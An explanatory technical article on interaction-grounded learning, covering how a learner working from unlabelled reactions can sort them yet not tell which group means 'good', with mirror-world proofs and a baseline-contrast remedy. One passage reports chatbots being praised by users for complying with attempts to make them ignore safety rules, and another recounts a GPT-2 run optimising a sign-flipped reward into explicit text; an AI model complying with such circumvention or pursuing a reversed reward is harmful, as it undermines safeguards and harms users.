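# Recovering which latent reward label means "good" when learning from unlabelled feedback

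## What is the learner trying to work out when feedback has no reward label?

Interaction-grounded learning (IGL) is a machine learning problem in which a program must learn to act well from reactions to its actions, without being told what those reactions mean. Ordinarily, a program that learns by acting receives a reward after each action, a number that measures how well the action went. Someone has to supply that number, for example by writing a formula, leaving a rating, or marking each attempt right or wrong. In IGL, the program receives no such number. It observes a reaction, such as a sound, gesture, click or brain signal, and has to learn both how to act and how to read the reactions from the same experience.

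*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) named the problem and gave it a mathematical form. Researchers who build robots and brain interfaces had already encountered it. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) described a chicken-and-egg problem in which a machine must understand a person's signals to learn a task from them, but must have worked with the person on some task to understand the signals. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) listed thumbs-up buttons, short written reviews, brain recordings and follow-up questions to conversational search systems among the places where the problem arises.

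### One round, step by step

We will use a small example throughout. A user has a machine with four actions, and in any situation the user wants exactly one of them. The user responds only with a chirp or a buzz. The user chirps with probability 0.9 after the good action and 0.1 after any bad action, and otherwise buzzes. The program that runs the machine, called the learner, starts out knowing none of these probabilities, so it does not know that a chirp means "good".

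Each round then goes as follows.

1. The environment draws a context x, the situation in which the learner has to act, and the learner observes it.
2. The learner picks an action a from a fixed list of K actions. Here K is 4.
3. The environment produces a latent reward r, which is 1 if the action was good and 0 if it was bad. The learner does not observe it.
4. The environment produces feedback y, here a chirp or a buzz, and the learner does observe that.

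After many rounds, the learner has a log of triples (x, a, y), none of which includes the reward r. A learner that picks actions uniformly at random chooses the good one a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 per round on average. This figure follows from the set-up, but letting the learner know and use it is a further, important assumption.

Two older problems differ from this one only in what the learner observes after acting. In supervised learning each context comes with the right answer, which amounts to the reward of every action, including those the learner did not take. In a contextual bandit (the name comes from the "one-armed bandit", the slot machine) the learner finds out the reward of the action it chose and nothing about the others, so it has to try actions out. Suppose that in some round the second action is the good one, the learner picks it, and the user chirps:

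| Setting | What the learner observes | In this round |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The reward of all four actions | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Contextual bandit | The reward of the chosen action | 1 |
| Interaction-grounded learning | A reaction with an unknown relation to the reward | chirp |

Xie and colleagues compared supervised learning, a bandit learner and an IGL learner on one task to see how much each loss of information lowers accuracy. The context was an image of a handwritten digit, and the action was to name the digit. In the IGL version, the feedback was an image of a handwritten 1 after a right answer and a handwritten 0 after a wrong one. With 60,000 examples, and averaged over 16 trials, supervised learning named 90.6% of digits correctly, the bandit learner 85.6% and the IGL learner 82.2%. The bandit and IGL results each varied by more than four points from trial to trial,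 so the further 3.4-point drop from losing the reward label was modest. The test was an easy one, though, because ones and zeros look quite different, and they note in the 2021 paper that an ordinary clustering method could have separated them.

### Policies, decoders and the quantities that measure them

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each context. The uniform policy gives each of the four actions probability 0.25 in every context. The expected return of a policy, V(π), is the average latent reward it receives. The uniform policy has V = 0.25, a policy that always chooses the good action has V = 1, and one that never chooses it has V = 0.

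Regret is the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best available policy π\*:

Regret(T) = T · V(π\*) − E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T].

In the example, choosing uniformly for 1,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000 − 250 = 750. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measures an IGL learner by the same regret as a bandit learner. Only someone outside the interaction who knows what the user wanted can compute this regret, because the IGL learner never observes the rewards in the sum.

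To choose between policies at all, the learner needs some substitute for r. This is the reward decoder, written ψ, a function that takes the feedback and returns a guess at the reward between 0 and 1. One decoder for the example returns 1 for a chirp and 0 for a buzz. The decoder slope measures how good such a guess is:

Δψ = E[ψ(y) | r = 1] − E[ψ(y) | r = 0],

that is, the decoder's average output after good actions minus its average output after bad ones. The decoder that counts chirps as 1 has slope 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One that returns 0.5 for either sound has slope 0 and is useless. One that counts buzzes as 1 has slope 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8: it separates good from bad just as sharply as the first, and reads every reaction backwards.

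The remaining definition concerns how the feedback comes about. Feedback is conditionally independent of context and action given the reward if, once r is fixed, knowing x and a tells nothing more about y. In the example, a bad action draws a chirp with probability 0.1 whichever of the three bad actions it was and whatever the situation. This is an assumption about the user, and it does a good deal of work. Under it, a policy with return V draws a chirp with overall probability

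0.9 · V + 0.1 · (1 − V) = 0.1 + 0.8 · V.

Better policies therefore produce more chirps, and the slope of that line is the decoder slope. A learner that counts chirps as reward will rank all policies correctly without ever observing a reward. A learner that counts buzzes as reward has the line 0.9 − 0.8 · V and ranks all policies in reverse. Its buzz count rises as it approaches the policy that never takes the good action, which has a regret of 1,000 per thousand rounds and is worse than picking at random.

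Real feedback can easily violate the assumption. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) describes a guessing game in which a person imagines a number, the machine displays a guess, and a scanner records the person's brain activity. The recording depends on both the number displayed (the action) and whether the guess was right (the reward).

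### Arms, speakers, chatbots and clicks

The founding paper opens with a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's control signals, and a similar system exists. In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) had twelve able-bodied volunteers watch a robot arm try to reach a target that the volunteer knew but the arm's controller did not. Seeing the arm move in the wrong direction evokes an error-related potential, a wave in the brain's electrical activity with peaks at around 300 and 500 milliseconds. A decoder looked for this wave in the volunteer's electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded from the scalp, and the controller used the decoder's output as a reward. The decoder was right about 74% of the time, which was accurate enough for the arm to reach an average of 12.75 targets per hundred actions, compared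 with 2.3 under random control.

That system did not have to solve the IGL problem, because its builders first collected brain responses with known labels. Before the arm started learning, each volunteer watched around 350 movements towards targets that the experimenters had set, 20% of them wrong. This took 25 minutes on average. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review of such systems, gives 20 to 30 minutes as the usual calibration time. Calibration sometimes has to be repeated, since the placement of the sensors and the interpretation of the signals can change over time. IGL is attractive here because it could let the arm calibrate itself while in use.

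A smart speaker has the same difficulty with sound. Xie and colleagues imagine one that learns how its owner shows pleasure or annoyance, including the owner's own words for approval and disapproval. Chatbot users already react in such ways often. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations turn by turn and found that reactions to the previous answer made up more than half of what users wrote in later turns. Most were negative. Users rephrased the request, said the answer was wrong, corrected it, or asked for what was missing.

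Such remarks can help a system a great deal if it understands them. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked language models to repair faulty answers with and without a comment from the user. They planted the errors and generated the comments so that they had a known truth to check against. A small model repaired 42.7% of the answers without the comment and 77.9% with it. But the model could interpret these comments because it had already learned English. It would have no such prior knowledge of a grunt that means "yes" in one household and "no" in another.

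A user's approval, even in plain English, doesn't establish that anyone else should want more of the same behaviour. In one of the two collections that Liu and colleagues studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to persuade the model to ignore its safety rules, and users praised it for complying. The latent reward in IGL is whatever the feedback reflects, which here is the user's satisfaction.

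The problem is harder to see with clicks, because people assume they know what a click means. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which articles or videos to show, commonly treat a click as a success, but a click can mean different things, and so can the absence of one. Microsoft Research, where several of the founding paper's authors worked, calls the click-through rate an imperfect reward whose pursuit naturally promotes clickbait. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of news readers who, 15% of the time, clicked on articles they strongly disliked, and another in which older users clicked more than three times as often as younger ones.

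One approach is to assume which signal means approval and correct for the remaining ambiguity. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that a user copies a chatbot's answer if and only if they like it and take the trouble to act. A copy therefore always means approval, but a missing copy is ambiguous, since the user may have disliked the answer or just not bothered to copy it. The learner in the chirp-and-buzz example has no such assumption to start from, so it can't rule out that the chirp is a complaint.

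### Sorting the reactions and naming the groups

Calibration, a shared language and a stipulated meaning for a copy each give the learner outside information about which reactions are good. Without them, the learner has to sort the reactions into two groups, one for each value of the latent reward, and decide which group is the good one (the sign).

The sorting is trivial in the example because there are only two sounds. Suppose the learner tries each of four actions a hundred times in one context and counts 11, 8, 91 and 10 chirps. The third action clearly draws a different reaction from the others, but it could be either the only action the user wants or the only one the user strongly dislikes.

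Richer feedback is harder to sort, and the reactions alone may not be enough to do it. Xie and colleagues show this with a variation on their digit task that has ten environments. In the first, a right answer brings an image of a zero and a wrong answer brings an image of any other digit. In the second, a one marks the right answer, and so on up to nine. If the learner guesses uniformly, it is right a tenth of the time, and all ten digits appear equally often in every environment. A clustering program would find the ten digits but have no basis for singling one out. Any decoder it produced would be the same for all ten environments, and in at least one of them would lead to a policy that is always wrong. Keeping the context and action with each image makes the sorting possible, because one digit then follows a different pattern of answers from the other nine. The learner still can't tell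 from this whether that digit marks success or failure.

Some methods carry out the two tasks in separate stages. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) mentions a brain-computer interface technique that first finds the groups by clustering, then uses a known, uneven ratio between the labels to work out which group is which. The 2022 action-inclusive version of IGL recovers the latent reward only "up to a sign ambiguity", as Xie and colleagues put it, and then must use extra information to choose between the two assignments, a step called symmetry breaking.

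Naming the groups is harder to check than forming them. The learner can detect a poor grouping from the log, because the groups depend less on the context and action than they would in a better grouping. But swapping the names of the two groups changes none of the contexts, actions or sounds in the log, so more records of the same kind cannot reveal a wrong name.

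## Why can a reward decoder and its exact opposite fit the same data?

A learner can sort the user's reactions perfectly but get the sign of the reward wrong, with no way to detect the error from its log. To prove this, we only need to describe a second world in which every reward is reversed but every observation is the same.

### The mirror world

Call the chirp-and-buzz example the original world, and suppose that in some context the good action is the third.

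In the mirror world, the user dislikes the third action and is happy with any of the other three. This user also swaps the meanings of the sounds, so a chirp signals displeasure. The user chirps with probability 0.1 after a good action and 0.9 after a bad one.

| Action | Reward, original world | Chance of a chirp, original world | Reward, mirror world | Chance of a chirp, mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
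| First | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Third | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The two worlds have opposite reward columns but identical chirp columns. The learner observes contexts, actions and sounds. The contexts have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does the sound that follows any given action, so each triple (x, a, y) has the same probability in both.

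This remains true if the learner adapts its choices as it goes. In the first round it has no history, so it chooses the same way in both worlds and hears a chirp with the same probability. Its history after one round therefore has the same distribution in both worlds, and so does its second choice. The same argument applies to every later round, so a cleverer experiment doesn't help the learner tell the worlds apart.

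The two worlds have opposite rewards, so a policy with value V in the original world has value 1 − V in the mirror world. For example, a policy that always takes the action that draws chirps has value 1 in the original world and 0 in the mirror world.

This limits every learner that has no further information. Suppose its choices earn v per round on average in the original world. It behaves identically in the mirror world, where it earns 1 − v. A perfect policy exists in both worlds, so the learner falls short by 1 − v in the original and by v in the mirror, and the larger of these is at least 0.5. No such learner can therefore guarantee a regret below 500 per thousand rounds. It could get close to 500 in both worlds by finding the action that draws chirps and then tossing a coin each round between it and one of the others.

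Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Every possible log is equally probable in the two worlds, so seeing the log doesn't change the odds between them. A designer who starts with 9-to-1 odds that chirps mean approval should still have 9-to-1 odds after a million rounds.

More accurate feedback wouldn't distinguish the two worlds either. The decoder that counts chirps as reward has slope 0.8 in the original world and −0.8 in the mirror world, so it separates good from bad equally well in both. If the user never made a mistake, the slopes would be 1 and −1, and the two worlds would still produce identical logs. Conditional independence doesn't exclude the mirror world, since the sound there also depends only on the reward.

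The two worlds differ in how much random choice earns, which is 0.25 in the original world and 0.75 in the mirror world. A designer might know that random choice is poor, and a learner told this in advance can discard the mirror world. The next section develops this remedy. It would fail for a machine with only two actions, one good and one bad in each context, because the mirror world would also have one good action per context and random choice would earn 0.5 in both worlds.

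### The general construction

Any IGL problem with a binary reward has a mirror image of this kind, as Xie and colleagues showed in their 2022 paper on action-inclusive feedback. Take an environment in which action a has average reward R₁(x, a) in context x, and in which feedback y has probability P₁(y | r, a) once the reward and action are fixed. Define a second environment by

R₂(x, a) = 1 − R₁(x, a) and P₂(y | r, a) = P₁(y | 1 − r, a).

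The chance of seeing y after action a in the second environment is then

P₂(y | x, a) = R₂(x, a) · P₂(y | 1, a) + (1 − R₂(x, a)) · P₂(y | 0, a)

= (1 − R₁(x, a)) · P₁(y | 0, a) + R₁(x, a) · P₁(y | 1, a),

which is P₁(y | x, a). The argument allows for random rewards and for feedback that depends on the action.

The preprint that Xie and colleagues last revised in October 2022 has a misprint in this example. The feedback condition has r on both sides, where one side needs 1 − r. The two worlds produce matching logs only if the rewards and the meanings of the sounds both reverse, but the printed condition reverses only the rewards. The third action would then be bad and draw chirps with probability 0.1, while the others would be good and draw them with probability 0.9, so a learner could distinguish the two worlds within a few rounds.

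The symmetry also appears in the training objective of the same paper. For each action separately, the method fits two functions with outputs between 0 and 1: a predictor f, which guesses the reward from the context, and a decoder ψ, which guesses it from the feedback. It rewards the pair for agreeing when the context and feedback come from the same round, and for disagreeing when they come from different rounds that the method has shuffled together. Written out, the loss to be minimised is

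−2 · (E[f · ψ] − E[f] · E[ψ]),

or minus twice the covariance of the two guesses. Replacing f by 1 − f and ψ by 1 − ψ changes the sign of both factors and leaves the covariance as it was.

Suppose the third action is the good one in a quarter of contexts. Let the predictor f be 1 in exactly those contexts, and let the decoder ψ be 1 for a chirp. Over the rounds in which the learner took the third action, E[f · ψ] = 0.25 · 0.9 = 0.225, E[f] = 0.25 and E[ψ] = 0.3, so the covariance is 0.225 − 0.075 = 0.15 and the loss is −0.3. With both functions reversed, the three averages are 0.675, 0.75 and 0.7, so the covariance is again 0.675 − 0.525 = 0.15 and the loss is again −0.3. Reversing only one function would raise the loss to +0.3. Training therefore makes the predictor and decoder agree, but both may be reversed, so the paper's guarantee for this step covers the absolute value of the decoder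 slope and not its sign.

### Feedback that repeats what the learner already knows

Swapping which reward label means "good" can leave the data unchanged, so a decoder and its exact opposite both remain candidates. Without some assumption about how the feedback is generated, there can be many more candidates, even if a perfect decoder exists.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with feedback that just copies the context and the action, y = (x, a). Suppose the machine's user makes no sound and a display shows "context 12, action 3". If the reward is a fixed function of context and action, then a lookup table can convert the display into the exact reward. But the learner already knew the context and the action, so the display doesn't help it fill in the table. In a single context with four actions, there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to mark each action good or bad, and all of them are compatible with every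 possible log. Whenever the learner has at least two policies to choose from, an algorithm that succeeds in one such environment must fail in another with the same observable data.

The assumption that the feedback contains the reward is therefore too weak to learn from. Conditional independence is stronger, and it rules out the copying display, which would still depend on the context and action once the reward was fixed. In the chirp-and-buzz example, it means that two actions with the same reward must draw chirps at the same rate. Suppose the rates in one context are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and each action's reward is fixed at 0 or 1. Then the first, second and fourth actions must share one reward, and the third must have the other. This leaves two of the sixteen possible reward patterns, the original and the one with every 0 and 1 swapped.

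### Ten digits that clustering cannot separate

Conditional independence helps only if the learner uses the contexts and actions. Clustering the feedback alone into a "good" and a "bad" group, then passing the result to an ordinary bandit learner as though it were an observed reward, does not work in general. Xie and colleagues showed this in 2021, using the ten digit environments mentioned in the last section as a counterexample.

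In environment i, the digit i marks a right answer. When the learner guesses uniformly, digit i appears with probability 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 and each other digit appears with probability 0.9 · 1/9 = 0.1. A clustering method therefore produces the same decoder in all ten environments.

Suppose the decoder's average output is lowest for the digit 0. In the environment where 0 marks a right answer, right answers get that lowest average as their decoded reward, while wrong answers get the mean of the other nine averages, which is higher. A bandit learner that optimises the decoded reward perfectly will therefore always give a wrong answer, so its policy has value 0 when the best has value 1. More data doesn't shrink this gap, because the proof already assumes an infinite amount.

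This argument doesn't strictly apply to a decoder that gives all ten digits the same average. But such a decoder would make every policy look equally good, so the bandit learner couldn't use it to choose between them.

The theorem is narrower than the mirror-world result because it applies only to methods that ignore which context and action each image came from. All ten environments satisfy the assumptions under which the 2021 paper proves that IGL works. A learner that keeps the contexts and actions can identify the special digit, but it then faces the mirror-world problem of deciding whether that digit means good or bad.

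### How many assignments fit the data?

In the chirp-and-buzz example, we have to determine only one sign, because every reaction in every context uses the same code. If the code can vary, the number of choices grows quickly.

| What determines the feedback | What remains open | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The reward, with two values | One sign | 2 |
| The reward and the action | One sign for each of K actions | 2 to the power K (16 for four actions) |
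| The reward and the user, whom the context identifies | One sign for each of n users | 2 to the power n (1,024 for ten users) |
| A reward with m values | The order of m groups | m! (120 for five values) |

These counts assume that the learner has sorted the feedback without error. If the code can vary with both the action and the user, each action-user pair has its own sign, so four actions and ten users give forty signs and about a trillion (2^40) possible assignments.

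Getting only some of the signs wrong also reduces the learner's reward. Suppose the learner decodes three of four actions correctly and one backwards, and each action is the good one in a quarter of contexts. Where the reversed action is good, all four actions look bad. Where another action is good, that action and the reversed one look equally good. If the learner breaks ties at random, it earns 0.25 in the first quarter of contexts and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of about 0.44. That is better than random choice but well below the 1 it would earn with every sign right, and the learner can't detect the error from its own estimates.

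The table omits some alternatives because they do no harm. In the chirp-and-buzz example, the log would look the same if the user always chirped when pleased and never otherwise, but was pleased by the third action only 90% of the time and by each of the others 10% of the time. A policy with value V in the original world has value 0.1 + 0.8 · V in this one, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. More generally, stretching or shifting the reward scale does no harm as long as the scale isn't reversed.

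### Where a swapped label does no harm

Many learning methods find hidden categories whose names are arbitrary, which is usually harmless. In rich-observation reinforcement learning, for example, a program receives a complicated input, such as a camera image, and has to work out which of a few underlying states it is in. A cleaning robot might discover that its images come from two rooms and call them room 1 and room 2. Swapping the numbers doesn't change its plans, because the robot observes its rewards and movements separately and links them to the same room under either name.

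Xie and colleagues adapt this way of finding hidden states by treating the latent reward as the hidden state. The method can still sort feedback into groups, but it can't tell which group should be labelled 0 and which 1, because the learner never observes the reward separately. The labels matter here because they are the numbers the learner tries to maximise. If it swaps them, it pursues the outcomes it should avoid.

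Statisticians call this symmetry label switching. It arises in mixture models, which describe data as coming from several hidden groups, each with its own distribution and share of the population. Swapping the labels of two groups, along with their distributions and shares, leaves the likelihood (the probability of the data under the model) unchanged. A model with J groups therefore has J! equally good solutions.

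A very similar ambiguity appears in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023), which studies a hidden yes-or-no outcome measured with error. The likelihood has 2! = 2 peaks. For example, suppose 30% of people test positive for a disease. This could equally mean that 25% have the disease and the test is right 90% of the time, or that 75% have it and the test is wrong 90% of the time. A doctor can dismiss the second possibility because nobody would market such a test, but the learner has no similar reason to think that a chirp is more likely to be praise.

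*Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017) advises against asking about "group 1" unless the label has its own meaning, such as the group with the largest variance. This is good advice for statistics, but it doesn't tell the IGL learner which group is good. The learner could define its first group as "outcomes that usually draw the rarer sound", which would pick out the same outcomes every time, but those outcomes would be good in the original world and bad in the mirror world. Any label defined by observable features has this problem, because the two worlds share all their observable features.

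Continuous hidden variables can be reversed in a similar way. *Clustering Multivariate Data using Factor Analytic Bayesian Mixtures* (2019) describes "sign switching", in which reversing both a hidden factor and the weights that connect it to the data leaves the likelihood unchanged. Even strong recent results on recovering hidden variables tend not to fix a direction. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, proves that under certain assumptions, unlabelled data determine the distribution of the hidden variables in a class of generative models up to an affine map, meaning a linear change of coordinates plus a shift. Such a map can reverse an axis. This hardly matters to someone who wants a useful description of the data, but if the axis is a reward, reversing it swaps good and bad.

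### A chooser who gets everything backwards

Watching people choose, instead of listening to their reactions, leaves the difficulty in place, because inferring what people want from their choices assumes that they are good at getting it. If a user operates the machine and keeps pressing the third button, we can infer that they want the third action only under that assumption.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer a reward function from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person's behaviour into two unknown parts. One is the reward function R. The other is a planner p, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's skill, bias and error. The observed policy is p(R). They then define the negative of a planner by

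(−p)(R) = p(−R).

The reversed planner applied to the reversed reward gives (−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R), which is the original policy. So a person who wants R and plans well behaves exactly like a person who wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible.

The same thing happens when choices are noisy. A common model makes the probability of choosing action a proportional to exp(β · R(a)), where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. If β = 2 and the reward is 1 for the third action and 0 for the others, the person picks the third action about 71% of the time. Changing β to −2 and the third action's reward to −1 leaves every exponent, and therefore every probability, unchanged. β plays the same role here as the decoder slope does in the chirp-and-buzz example.

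Preferring simple explanations does not usefully help a learner choose between a planner-reward pair and its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Negating both the planner and the reward takes only a short extra instruction, so the two explanations have nearly the same length. A preference for simplicity can even favour worse explanations, such as a person with no preferences and a planner that outputs the observed behaviour regardless. That explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of human preferences and biases needs much more.

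The result depends on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could design a language that gives the correct explanation a very short code, but they would have to know the correct explanation already.

More observation would not help either. The argument already assumes that the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, and this ambiguity, unlike some others in inverse reinforcement learning, can remain even after the learner has watched the person in many environments. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the learner follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest possible regret, the same fraction as in the mirror world.

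People nevertheless infer each other's wishes from behaviour, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not drawn from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a machine would need some too. For the chirp-and-buzz learner, one assumption about whether random choice does well or badly would be enough.

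### True and false in language models

A similar ambiguity affects attempts to read off what a language model represents as true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, without any labels. They trained it to be confident and to give the "yes" and "no" answers to each question probabilities that add up to one. A probe that swaps true and false meets both conditions equally well, so for their evaluation they took whichever labelling scored higher. They also proposed a way to tell, in principle, which group is which. If two statements fall into opposite groups, joining them with "and" makes a false statement, so the group that contains the joined statement is the false one. This works only if the model represents "and" reliably, since exchanging true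 and false turns "and" into "or". In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still used known answers to choose the direction of their unsupervised probes. They also found that when they asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

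### A reversed sign in the code

A programming mistake can also flip the sign of a reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a case in which GPT-2 was being trained to continue stories in a positive, happy tone, and a code change reversed the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying too far from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Human raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep during training, so they discovered the problem only after it had finished.

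The incident shows how bad the result can be when a capable optimiser pursues a reversed reward, since it heads for the worst outcome it can find. But the cause was different from the ambiguity in IGL. The raters' instructions fixed what a high rating meant, so anyone who compared the recorded ratings with the model's output could see that something was wrong. An IGL learner in the mirror world can pursue the wrong outcomes even when its code has no bugs. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going badly, much as Toyota's workers can pull a cord to halt a production line. Such a safeguard relies on everyone agreeing beforehand what the stop signal means.

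## How does a policy known to be poor reveal which label means good?

In the chirp-and-buzz example, a designer who knows that random choice does badly can rule out the mirror world. The 2021 paper by Xie and colleagues turns this knowledge into a single quantity that the learner maximises. This section assumes unlimited data, so every average is exact.

### Why it isn't enough to maximise the decoded reward

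The learner has to choose a policy π and a decoder ψ. An obvious way to score a pair is by its decoded return,

V(π, ψ) = E[ψ(y)] when π chooses the actions,

which is the average reward that the decoder reports. If the decoder counts chirps, the best policy has a decoded return of 0.9.

But a decoder that returns 1 for every sound has a decoded return of 1 under every policy. This is higher than the decoded return of any useful decoder, but the learner can't use it to choose between policies.

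The 2021 paper avoids this by measuring each decoded return against that of a baseline policy π_base, whose true average reward the designer knows to be low:

J(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_base, ψ).

We call this the contrast. The decoder that always returns 1 now scores 1 − 1 = 0. A pair can score above zero only if its decoder's output changes with the learner's behaviour.

### The contrast as a product

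Let ψ₁ be the decoder's average output when r is 1, and let ψ₀ be its average output when r is 0. The decoder slope is Δψ = ψ₁ − ψ₀. The derivation has four steps.

1. Split the decoded return by the latent reward. A policy with value V(π) takes a good action with probability V(π), so V(π, ψ) = V(π) · E[ψ(y) | r = 1, π] + (1 − V(π)) · E[ψ(y) | r = 0, π].
2. Replace the two conditional averages by ψ₁ and ψ₀. This step uses conditional independence, which makes the averages the same under every policy.
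3. Collect terms: V(π, ψ) = ψ₀ + V(π) · Δψ.
4. Subtract the same expression for the baseline. The ψ₀ terms cancel, leaving

J(π, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_base)) · Δψ.

The contrast therefore equals the policy's true improvement over the baseline times the decoder slope. The learner doesn't observe either factor separately, but it can estimate their product from its log.

Everything after the second step depends on conditional independence. Zhang and colleagues objected in 2024 that this assumption is unrealistic in many applications because people react differently to the same outcome. If the averages in the second step varied with the policy, a policy could raise its decoded return by reaching contexts or taking actions that produce more chirps for other reasons.

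### Two ways to make the product large

A product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. The learner can thus achieve a positive contrast with a better-than-baseline policy and a correct decoder, or with a worse-than-baseline policy and a reversed decoder. Here are the four extreme cases in the example, with uniform choice as the baseline:

| Policy | Decoder counts | Decoded return | Baseline's decoded return | Contrast |
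|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good action | Chirps | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Always the good action | Buzzes | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always a bad action | Chirps | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Always a bad action | Buzzes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The correct pair scores 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and the reversed pair scores 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, so a learner that maximises the contrast picks the correct pair.

A poor policy has more room to improve than to get worse. Random choice produces chirps 30% of the time and buzzes 70% of the time. A different policy can raise the chirp rate to 90%, but no policy can raise the buzz rate above 90%. If random choice is poor, then chirps mean "good", because they are the sound that can become much more common.

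The small log in the first section shows the same pattern. The four actions, tried 100 times each, drew 11, 8, 91 and 10 chirps, a total of 120 in 400 rounds. Always taking the third action would raise the chirp rate from 30% to about 91%, a contrast of 0.61. The best policy for buzzes always takes the second action and would raise the buzz rate from 70% to about 92%, a contrast of 0.22.

When exactly one of K actions is good, the correct pair scores (1 − 1/K) · Δψ and the reversed pair scores (1/K) · Δψ, so the correct pair scores K − 1 times as much. That is three times as much with four actions and nine times as much with ten. With two actions, random choice earns 0.5 and both pairs score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the contrast can't determine the sign, as the mirror-world argument implied.

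The designer can break this tie with a different baseline. Suppose the two-action machine has an old control program known to take the good action only 30% of the time. The correct pair scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 against this baseline, and the reversed pair scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24.

Training can still end at the reversed pair, because it is a local maximum. Suppose a learner adjusts its policy and decoder in small steps to raise the contrast, starting with a worse-than-baseline policy and a backwards decoder. Making the policy worse or the decoder more strongly reversed raises the contrast, so the search can end at 0.20 without reaching 0.60. Unlimited data wouldn't prevent this, but the learner could search from several starting points and keep the pair with the highest contrast.

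### What the contrast adds to clustering

The contrast also solves the task with ten digit environments, in which clustering the feedback alone fails. In the environment where a seven marks a right answer, random guessing produces each digit 10% of the time, while a policy that always answers correctly gets a seven every time. A decoder that returns 1 for a seven and 0 for any other digit therefore has a contrast of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

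No other digit can become as common as the seven, because even a policy that is always wrong draws each of the other nine only a ninth of the time. The average output of the opposite decoder, which returns 1 for everything except a seven, can rise only from 0.9 to 1, a contrast of 0.1. Maximising the contrast therefore both identifies the special digit and gives it the right meaning, neither of which clustering could do.

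### How poor does the baseline have to be?

The 2021 paper states a sufficient condition, its second assumption, under the name identifiability. It requires a decoder ψ\* in the learner's decoder class that satisfies

(V(π\*) − V(π_base)) · Δψ\* − V(π_base) ≥ η

for some margin η greater than 0. The first term is the score of the correct pair. The second is a ceiling on the score of any reversed pair, since a policy's value can't fall below 0 and a decoder's slope can't fall below −1. In the example the margin is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

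This condition is stricter than necessary, because it guards against a perfectly reversed decoder even when the feedback is too noisy for one to exist. We can find the exact condition if the decoder class contains the opposite 1 − ψ of every decoder ψ in it. Let D be the largest slope in the class, and assume it is above zero. The most negative slope is then −D. If V_max and V_min are the values of the best and worst policies available to the learner, the two maxima are

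(V_max − V(π_base)) · D and (V(π_base) − V_min) · D.

The factor D appears in both, so the correct maximum is higher exactly when

V_max + V_min > 2 · V(π_base).

The baseline must be closer to the worst available policy than to the best. This holds in the example, where 1 + 0 is greater than 0.5. In the mirror world the same sum is less than 1.5, so the learner would choose the wrong pair. The designer has to know from another source which case applies.

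The condition no longer depends on how accurate the feedback is. Suppose the user is less consistent, and chirps 65% of the time after a good action and 35% of the time after a bad one. The slope is now 0.3, and the correct pair scores 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, which is below the baseline value of 0.25, so the 2021 assumption fails. But the reversed pair scores only 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the learner still chooses correctly. Noisier feedback does shrink the gap between the two scores, from 0.40 to 0.15, so a learner estimating them from a finite log is more likely to rank them in the wrong order.

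A baseline can even succeed more than half the time. Suppose that in half of all situations the user is happy with any action, and in the other half wants exactly one of the four. Random choice then earns 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.625. The best policy earns 1 and the worst earns 0.5, because even the worst policy can't displease the user in the easy situations. Their sum of 1.5 exceeds 1.25, which is twice what random choice earns. With the usual slope of 0.8, the correct pair scores 0.30 and the reversed pair 0.10.

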